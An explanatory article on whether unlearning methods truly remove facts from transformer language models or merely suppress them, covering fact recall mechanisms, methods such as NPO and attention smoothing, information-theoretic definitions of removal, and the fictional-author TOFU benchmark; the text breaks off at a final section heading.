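# Whether knowledge can be removed from transformer models or only hidden from probing

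## How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training on an enormous body of writing gives it grammar and general knowledge, along with facts, passages and personal details that someone may later want removed. A private person may invoke a legal right to be forgotten, or a publisher may object that the model reproduces its books. Training a new model without the data would solve the problem, but it costs far too much to repeat for each request. Researchers therefore change the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. This is called unlearning.

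Several such methods stop a model from stating a fact, but researchers dispute whether they remove the fact or only hide it. Removal means that no feasible method can extract the information from the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. Hiding, or suppression, means that the weights still hold the information but the model no longer expresses it, which can look the same as removal from outside the model.

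*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a test set about 200 invented authors. The model GPT-4 wrote each author's biography as 20 questions with answers, based on attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' jobs. One invented author, Nikolai Abilov, was born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952 and writes African American literature. No real text mentions these people, so a model can learn about them only from the biographies, and experimenters can compare it with an otherwise identical model that was not trained on them. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, did learn the facts from this training. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

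### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It tends to split unusual names into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. The older model GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

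Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to what was already there:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention contribution, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the feed-forward contribution. Because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, information an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

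Attention is the only part that moves information from one token to another. It multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and so produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the resulting scores to mix their values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

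$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives one score for each pair of tokens, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising the number $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so a modest lead in score becomes a large share of the total weight. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a divisor to this formula, the attention temperature, which equals 1 in ordinary use and spreads the weights more evenly when it is higher. Each layer runs this operation in many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

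*Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (Dinh, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares attention to memory, with the query as a retrieval cue, the keys as an index, and the values as the stored content. Recall can then fail because the content is missing, or because the content is there but the cue does not match it, which the paper likens to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. This is very nearly the distinction between removing knowledge and hiding it. The comparison needs some care because the lasting memory is in the weights. In any one pass, the keys and values come from the tokens of the text at hand, so whatever a head retrieves must either have reached those tokens' hidden states beforehand or come from the head's own matrices.

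The feed-forward part (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron) handles each token separately:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_F\,\sigma\big(W_I(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

The first matrix, $W_I$, scores the hidden state against many learned patterns. The function $\sigma$ damps the weak matches, and the second matrix, $W_F$, adds one vector for each pattern that matched well. Researchers often describe this as a key-value memory, where the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.

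After the last transformer layer, an output layer converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It therefore generates a name such as Abilov's in pieces, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

### From the name to the birthplace

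Suppose a model trained on TOFU receives the words "Nikolai Abilov was born in the city of". The next token should begin the word "Astana". Which part of the model supplies that token?

In a classic experiment, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 true statements, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", which usually disrupted the answer. The third run kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the normal run. If this brought the answer back, that state carried information important to producing it. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of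 the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward contributions had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered later, at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the position where the model produces the answer.

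Geva and colleagues traced the intermediate steps in GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. They translated each hidden state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and examined the top 50. At the last token of a subject's name, the share of these tokens related to the subject grows over successive layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", they include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling ten consecutive early feed-forward updates reduced that share by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. The feed-forward layers thus add many attributes to the representation of the name before the model selects the one the prompt calls for.

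The model selects the attribute at the final position of the prompt. In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2, at least one attention update to that position had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention does not simply pass along the highest-ranked token there. Information from the words of the relation ("is owned by", "was born in") reaches the final position first and determines which attribute is selected.

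On this account, early layers would combine the pieces of Abilov's name at its last token. Feed-forward layers would then add information there that training has associated with the name, including Kazakhstan, his genre and Astana, each to some degree. The phrase "born in the city of" would shape the hidden state at the end of the prompt so that its queries match information about birthplaces. In the upper layers, attention would copy information about Astana from the name's hidden state to the end of the prompt, and the output layer would give Astana the highest probability.

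This is an extrapolation, because neither group studied facts added to a model by a short round of extra training, and both gave the model the subject and asked for the attribute. One of the TOFU questions about Abilov does the reverse, giving the date and place of birth and asking for the author's name. A memorised association between a cue and what follows it need not work equally well in both directions or be stored in the same weights.

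In this early work, Geva and colleagues also found that some attention heads encode facts as well as moving information. For 30.2% of the cases in GPT-2 where attention extracted the answer, and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose own matrices map the subject to the attribute. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model's layers.

### Disputes over the location of facts

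Meng and colleagues supported their account by rewriting a single feed-forward matrix so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris, and the change carried over to other wordings of the question. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested 652 facts in GPT-J and found that a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored. Edits in early and middle layers worked well even for facts that tracing had located elsewhere. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for the particular fact raised this only to 94.8%. This matters for unlearning because an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the fact seems to be stored.

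Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing experiments on several model families. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contributed more to recall than feed-forward layers did. The evidence is somewhat mixed. In one test attention had a strong effect and in a second it had very little, so the researchers used a harsher intervention to decide between the two.

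The most direct challenge to the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), who call it "simplistic and misleading" in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested how few layers have to process a name before the model can produce the right attribute. For the mother tongue of Angela Merkel, they let some layers process Merkel's name and fed the skipped layers hidden states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still produced "German", the skipped layers were not needed. Across 2,000 facts per model, a minimal route through the layers took about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial lookup of the token vectors as one step. These routes often skipped layers in between. For more than 80% of the facts in both models, the search also found a second,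 usually deeper route to the same answer.

If a fact has a spare route, an unlearning method could break the usual route and leave the spare intact, but this is still a conjecture. Hochman and colleagues found the spare routes by intervening in the model, and they say it is unclear whether a model normally uses them or whether they are left over from training.

The older view still appears in recent papers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites a long series of studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains recall through attention that routes information and feed-forward layers that retrieve facts. This division of labour probably holds as a rough description of many models, but it is a much weaker guide to where in a model to remove a fact.

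### The common unlearning methods

An unlearning experiment uses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which the model must perform as well as before. In TOFU, the forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors. Most methods train the model a little further on the sum of two objectives, one that disrupts its answers on the forget set and one that protects its answers on the retain set.

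Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget-set answers less probable rather than more. It has no built-in stopping point, so it easily ruins the rest of the model as well.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is meant to cure that. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) presents it as a "drop-in fix" for gradient ascent that treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response, with no preferred response beside it. The loss, as *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) writes it out, is

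$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the changing model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before unlearning, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Once the answer has become much less likely than it was at the start, the loss flattens out near zero and the push on the weights fades.

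*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, text from the forget set produces hidden states that point in a fixed random direction, while hidden states for other text stay close to what they were before training.

The simplest method is to train the model to answer "I don't know". Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of 100 such replies and trained the model on these pairs and the retain set. A related method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In this case, the refusal is the preferred response and the old answer is the rejected one.

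Three test sets recur in this research. TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the "de facto testbed" of the field, covers facts about invented people. *MUSE* (2024) uses news articles and books to represent the removal of copyrighted text. WMDP, by Li and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.

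### Reciting a text and knowing a fact

"Memorisation" covers two abilities, and a model can have one without the other. A model has memorised a passage verbatim if it continues the passage word for word when given the opening. Factual knowledge is the ability to supply the passage's content when asked a question in different words. Dinh and colleagues study verbatim memorisation. They gave models 512 tokens from a published book and kept only the passages where the next 40 tokens the model produced matched the original.

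MUSE measures both verbatim recall and knowledge. The verbatim score reflects how much of the original wording the model reproduces. The knowledge score reflects how well it answers questions that GPT-4 wrote to be answerable from the excerpt but not from common knowledge. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the two scores side by side. The last row gives the scores of a reference model retrained without the forget set, which show how a model performs when it has never seen that material.

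| Model | Books, verbatim | Books, knowledge | News, verbatim | News, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.471 | 0.579 | 0.644 |
| After NPO | 0.601 | 0.441 | 0.426 | 0.598 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.145 | 0.303 | 0.202 | 0.328 |

NPO removed much of the model's ability to recite the books but very little of its knowledge of them, so a result about exact passages does not necessarily apply to facts like Abilov's birthplace. In the bottom row, a model never trained on the books still gets a knowledge score of 0.303, presumably from lucky guesses and overlap with other sources. Unlearning should therefore aim for that score rather than zero.

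### Outputs, hidden states and weights

One can look for Abilov in what the model writes, in its hidden states while it processes a text, or in its weights.

Although outputs are the easiest evidence to inspect, they are also the most likely to mislead. In an example from *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), a model trained on TOFU answers a question about Abilov's prizes with the "Tolstoy Literary Award". After unlearning with DPO, it replies, "I'm not sure I can answer that." Models that were never trained on facts about Abilov respond differently. Asked who was born in Astana on his February birth date, the retrained model of Zhai and colleagues names Yevgeny Grimkov, a cyberpunk writer. Another retrained model, in *Position* (2024), gives no name and says the author writes historical fiction. Language models commonly invent a fluent answer when they lack a fact, so a refusal is, if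 anything, a sign that somebody has intervened.

Matching the reference model's answer does not prove that a model no longer stores the fact either. The model that Zhai and colleagues unlearned with NPO also answers "Yevgeny Grimkov", as a model trained without the data does. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) includes a test question that mentions *Kazakhstan Echoes*, a book that TOFU attributes to Abilov, and an unlearned version of the small model Phi-1.5B still connects the book with his life in Astana. The two answers come from different models, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that a single reply is weak evidence of what a model retains.

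Hidden states can hold information that never reaches the output. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small separate model that tries to read a given piece of information from the hidden states. But a hidden state exists only while the model processes a particular text, and a poor cue may not bring information about Abilov into it. The weights persist from one prompt to the next, and removal is defined in terms of them. Nobody can yet read a biography directly from billions of weights, so researchers usually test indirectly, by training the unlearned model briefly and checking whether the forgotten facts return faster than they should.

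When a model that used to name Nikolai Abilov no longer does, the central question is whether the information about him is gone from its weights or still there but no longer output.

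## What would count as removing knowledge

Whether information about Nikolai Abilov is gone from a model depends partly on which of three standards researchers use, since a model can meet one and fail another. Under the retraining standard, unlearning succeeds if nobody can tell the resulting model from one that never saw the forget set. Under the information standard, it succeeds if the weights no longer depend on the answer in any way. Under the relative standard, it succeeds only against a particular extractor, meaning someone with a given amount of data, computing power and access to the model.

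### The retraining standard

A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone cannot have learned anything from the forget set, so it is the natural picture of ignorance. Training involves chance, however, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, and the same data produce a somewhat different model each time. A strict definition therefore has to compare probability distributions over models. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines exact unlearning in this way. With slightly different letters, the condition is

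$$\mathcal{L}\big(M(A(D),D,F)\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(A(D\setminus F)\big)$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data, $F$ the forget set, $M$ the unlearning method and $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of the resulting weights. Approximate unlearning only requires the two sides to be close. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) treats closeness as a game in which an adversary tries to tell the two kinds of model apart, and the method is as good as the limit on the adversary's advantage over guessing.

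Under this standard, a model fails if it shows traces of the deletion itself, for example by refusing every question about Abilov. It may still contain as much knowledge as a model that was never trained on the deleted material.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) object that nobody can prove from a model's weights how they were produced. Each training step averages the adjustments that a small batch of examples calls for, and two different batches can produce almost the same average. A model's owner could therefore go through the training log and replace every batch that contains an unwanted example with one that lacks it but produces nearly the same step. The log would then show a plausible route to the existing weights without the unwanted data, although the owner had changed nothing in the model. Thudi and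 colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so anyone who claims it must let outsiders audit the procedure.

Forging is harder than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much unavoidable rounding differences change a training step when someone repeats it honestly. The errors in existing forgeries were much larger than this variation, often by several orders of magnitude, so a verifier with the log could detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that the chance of finding a forging example at random is vanishingly small unless someone engineers the data.

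The logical point still holds, because you cannot tell from finished weights how they were trained. It matters most to a regulator who must establish that a company did not use someone's data, and less to the question of whether the weights still hold Abilov's birthplace. Unlike someone who retrains honestly, a forger has to study the Abilov examples to choose substitutes that imitate them, so information about Abilov can enter the weights through that choice.

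A more practical difficulty is that the outcome of unlearning can depend on the order of the original training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to one of the datasets. Unlearning was generally slowest when the model had learned that dataset last. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the targeted responses by 7.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 0.18 if it had learned them last. For simple linear models, Yu and colleagues proved that gradient ascent makes two models trained in different orders diverge exponentially, so at most one of them can end up matching the retrained model. The proof covers only methods that use the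 forget set alone, and many language-model methods also train on the retain set.

### The information standard

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from the fact itself. Was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949? The answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and the training texts had reflected that. If unlearning really removed the fact, the final weights should not be predictably different in that alternative world. They may still vary because training is random, but the variation must have nothing to do with the founding year. In symbols,

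$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally likely answers there is one bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the weights can hold anything from zero to one bit about the founding year.

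This condition concerns the weights, so a model cannot meet it just by declining to answer. But a model that unlearning has completely broken does meet it, so experimenters have to check separately that the model still performs well on the retain set.

Nobody can train thousands of language models in alternative histories to measure $I$ directly. Deeb and Roger therefore use accuracy over many independent facts as a stand-in, and a standard inequality connects the two. If some way of reading the weights gives the right answer with probability $p$, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, then

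$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)\;\ge\;1-h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At 75% accuracy, $h$ is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits, so the weights hold at least about 0.19 bits about the fact. If accuracy averages 75% over 100 independent facts of this kind, the weights hold at least about 19 bits about them in total.

| Accuracy with two equally likely answers | Information that must remain, in bits per fact |
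|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | at least 0.19 |
| 50% | at least 0 |
| 75% | at least 0.19 |
| 90% | at least 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The first two rows matter in practice because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct answer. A model that reliably avoids 1948 reveals the year as surely as one that reliably produces it, so accuracy well below chance is also a sign of failure.

The inequality also implies that when mutual information is small, even the best possible guesser has limited accuracy. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses a bound of this type to show that this holds for a guesser trying to detect the influence of the forget data. If the weights carried 0.01 bits of information about the founding year, no reader of the weights could guess it with more than about 56% accuracy.

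Experimenters measure accuracy to infer how much information a model contains, but 50% accuracy on a two-way question does not prove that it contains none. Suppose a model had just two weights, each either +1 or −1. Training sets the first by a coin toss, then gives the second the same value if the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and the opposite value if it dates from 1949. Each weight alone is random, so anyone who examines only one will get the year right half the time. Multiplying the two always gives the right year, because together they contain the full bit. Deeb and Roger treat high accuracy as proof of high mutual information, but chance accuracy only as a sign that it is "probably low". They state that their own test, which retrains the model on some of the facts and checks the others, cannot guarantee removal.

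They also restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can infer that it wasn't founded a million years ago, and an unlearning method shouldn't have to erase that kind of common sense.

Other researchers also measure unlearning in bits, but they measure information in a model's hidden states rather than its weights. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's outputs can be free of information that its hidden states still carry. Their theorem holds the weights fixed and lets the answer vary from prompt to prompt. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares a model's hidden representations before and after unlearning and calls the information they still share "residual knowledge". A result of zero on either measure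 would be evidence that the hidden states do not carry the fact on the prompts tested. It would not show that the weights are free of the fact, since a different prompt might bring it out.

### Removal as a matter of degree

In the example with two weights, the amount of information that a person finds depends on what that person is able to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a general theory on this observation. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the ordinary measure these messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anybody with realistic means they are noise. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the reader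 is able to use:

$$\text{usable information}=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid E)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average error that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves when predicting $Y$ without evidence, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid E)$ is the lowest average error after seeing the evidence $E$. The error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the right answer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

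Under this definition, the two weights together contain zero usable bits for a reader who can only add up the separate evidence from each weight, because neither weight favours a year on its own. They contain one full bit for a reader who can multiply them. The same thing can happen in real networks. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation which encodes something in a highly nonlinear form can be rich in total information but poor in usable information.

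Computation can increase usable information, but not Shannon information. For example, decrypting a message makes it readable without adding to its contents. Similarly, a little further training might make a forgotten fact accessible again without supplying the fact itself.

The theory of Xu and colleagues, though not written about unlearning, supports the view that "hidden" and "removed" are two ends of a single scale, which measures the effort needed to recover a fact. At the low end, a plain question is enough. Further along, the extractor needs a clever rewording, then a probe trained on hidden states, then a training run, then perhaps a search that nobody has yet devised. At the high end, getting the fact out of the weights takes as much effort as finding it without the model. The weights then give an extractor no advantage, and it is hard to say what more removal could require.

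There are good reasons to define removal in terms of usable information. Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, and a language model has billions of weights. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples with a known margin of error, as long as the set of prediction methods is not too complex. Cryptographers made the same choice when they began to define security against adversaries with limited resources. Requiring exactly zero mutual information is also too strict, since a model that retained a millionth of a bit about the founding year would fail even though nobody could use what remained. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety may require, because making dangerous information sufficiently hard to reach could be enough.

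The law also sometimes requires less than removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to suppress certain search results in the relevant countries, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Even the definition that knowledge is removed when no *feasible* method can extract it leans towards the relative standard, because what is feasible depends on who is trying.

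Defenders of the information standard can reply that even for an independent, unguessable fact, there is still a yes-or-no question: would these weights have been predictably different if the World Health Organization had begun in 1949? They can point out that an encrypted message still contains information even if an interceptor can't read it. The effort needed to extract a fact also changes over time. If someone invents a better extraction method next year, a fact that counted as removed will count as hidden even though the weights are the same, so the earlier verdict would have described the available methods more than the model.

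This reply seems right about what the words mean, but even the yes-or-no question can be answered only once we specify what the extractor holds besides the weights. Suppose the developer of the two-weight model deletes the first weight but keeps a copy. The remaining weight is random, so its mutual information with the answer is exactly zero. Yet anyone who has the copy can combine it with the model and recover the year.

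Under either view, if an extractor who did not already have an unguessable fact gets it out of a model, the fact was in the weights. A failed attempt puts a limit only on what that extractor, or a weaker one, could use.

### Facts that a model can work out again

Much of what people want removed is at least partly guessable. Bogen and colleagues collect cases in which even full retraining would not prevent the unwanted output. A model retrained without a particular phone number might still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. A model trained on similar people may also correctly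 infer someone's state of health if a user includes that person's address and demographic details in the prompt.

Even retraining is ambiguous in such cases, because someone has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spiderman should also mean removing photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. The character remains recoverable if the forget set is narrow, but broadening it also removes much that nobody objected to.

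The standards give different results for these facts. A model that re-derives a fact from the retain set meets the retraining standard, because the retrained model would do the same. But it fails the information standard because its weights still depend on the answer through the related material, which is why Deeb and Roger leave out guessable facts. *LoTUS* (2025) suggests a way to separate what a model learned only from the forgotten data from what the remaining data also supports. It splits the information a classifier has captured from a subset of its training data into a global part and a part specific to that subset, and aims to remove only the specific part.

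*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter requirement. It counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if the fact lies outside the deductive closure of the facts that remain, meaning everything that follows from them under a given set of rules. Suppose a model must forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both can deduce the forgotten fact under the test's rules, which ignore stepchildren.

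The researchers tested this on 400 family relationships among 100 invented people, linked by 48 rules. There is usually more than one way to block a deduction. If it depends on who someone's father is and who someone's husband is, removing either fact is enough. For more than half the facts, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would block the deduction. They then used four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to try to remove a single fact from each of four models. The methods either left enough facts in the model to deduce the removed one or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

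*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more selective method. In its example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings can be inferred because both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley. The method maps the related facts as a network, weights each link by the model's confidence in it, and finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route from Ron to Ginny. If the model assigns higher confidence to Arthur being Ron's father than to his being Ginny's, the method removes the link between Arthur and Ginny. In tests on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, Wang and colleagues found that target facts could still be inferred when unlearning left the supporting facts in place.

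Deep unlearning addresses a real problem, but it is different from the problem of hiding. A model that infers from their parentage that Ron and Ginny are siblings may not have stored the sibling fact. Deep unlearning may also remove too much, since a person who wants one relationship forgotten may not want the model to forget the whole family.

Such facts are poor evidence in the dispute over removal, because a model may infer the correct answer after unlearning. Abilov's birthplace is a mild example. A model that had lost it but kept the title of his book *Kazakhstan Echoes* could guess the country and then try its capital, Astana. His date of birth, 7 February 1952, is a better test, because the day can't be inferred from other facts about him.

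## The case that flattening makes a model forget

Zare Zade and colleagues write that their method, Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), "erases factual information". Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular answers, while refusal training teaches the model to give a stock reply instead. In their view, these methods leave in place the model's learned tendency to attend strongly from certain tokens to certain others, which produced the answer. To complete "Nikolai Abilov was born in the city of", for instance, the last token has to draw on the name. They argue that if training weakens such links, the model loses the fact. On a conference poster, they describe this as targeting "the root cause of memorization".

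### Raising the temperature

ASU adds one number to the attention formula, the temperature $\tau$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;\tau)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose that in one attention head, the last token of the Abilov prompt has attention scores of 4 for the end of his name, 1 for "born", and 0 for two other tokens. These scores have already been divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. They are then divided by the temperature before the softmax turns them into weights.

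| Temperature | Name | "born" | Each other token | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 2.3 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.29 |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention. It is $-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on token $i$, and it is zero when one token has all the weight. Smoothing dilutes the signal from the name, but the name keeps the largest weight at every finite temperature.

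Zare Zade and colleagues prove that entropy never falls as the temperature rises. If $a_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\bar a$ is the average score under the current weights, then

$$\frac{d\alpha_i}{d\tau}=\frac{\alpha_i(\bar a-a_i)}{\tau^2}$$

Tokens that score above the average therefore lose weight and tokens below it gain. In the example, the average at $\tau=1$ is 3.73, so only the name loses. Substituting the softmax weights into the formula for entropy gives $H=\ln Z-\bar a/\tau$, where $Z$ is the sum of the terms $e^{a_i/\tau}$. When one differentiates this, two terms cancel and leave

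$$\frac{dH}{d\tau}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\frac{d\bar a}{d\tau}=\frac{\text{Var}(a)}{\tau^3}\ge 0$$

The variance of the scores can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the scores are equal. In the example it is 0.88 at $\tau=1$, so entropy at first rises at 0.88 nats per unit of temperature. By $\tau=2.3$ the rate has fallen to about 0.25.

The proof covers a single head whose scores stay fixed. ASU raises the temperature in every layer at once, which changes the hidden states that reach later layers and therefore the scores in those layers. The proof also concerns how evenly a head attends, and even attention need not produce an uncertain answer. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so for facts.

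### A smoothed teacher and its student

Zare Zade and colleagues use the smoothed model, which runs at a higher temperature, as a frozen "teacher" whose predictions serve as a target. The "student" starts as a copy of the original model, with ordinary attention, and training changes its weights until it imitates the teacher on the forget set. Permanently raising the original model's temperature would blur its predictions on every prompt, including those about authors it should remember, and anyone could undo the change by setting $\tau$ back to 1.

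Both models receive a question from the forget set together with the correct answer. At each token of the answer, they predict what comes next from the question and the part of the answer before that point. The loss compares these predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASU}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_t^{\text{teacher}}\,\big\|\,P_t^{\text{student}}\big)$$

This is the loss for one answer of $n$ tokens, and training averages it over the forget set. $P_t^{\text{teacher}}$ and $P_t^{\text{student}}$ are the two models' predictions for token $t$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For example, if the teacher gives Astana a probability of 0.1, Almaty 0.5 and all other cities 0.4, while the student still gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the divergence is about 1.76. It reaches zero when the student agrees with the teacher,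 so ASU has a natural stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks.

A retain loss protects everything else. The ASU-GD version continues ordinary training on the retain set, while the ASU-KL version keeps the student's predictions on that set close to the original model's.

To choose the temperature, Zare Zade and colleagues start at 1 and double it until the teacher's output is gibberish, which almost always happens above 4. They then search below that point for the range, often 2 to 3, in which the output loses the facts but stays coherent. They settled on 2.3 for all the TOFU tasks, though the exact value made little difference. On the task of forgetting ten authors, raising the temperature from 2.0 to 2.8 increased ASU-GD's forgetting score from 75.7 to 81.6 out of 100 and lowered its utility from 74.2 to 71.4. At 3.0 the forgetting score fell to 75.0.

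The loss compares only the two models' predictions, so the student can learn to match the outputs produced with smoothed attention without flattening its own attention. It might weaken the link between the prompt and Abilov's name, as the argument for this procedure assumes. But it might also change its feed-forward layers, or learn to override Astana late in the computation while earlier layers still retrieve it.

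### Facts suffer before grammar

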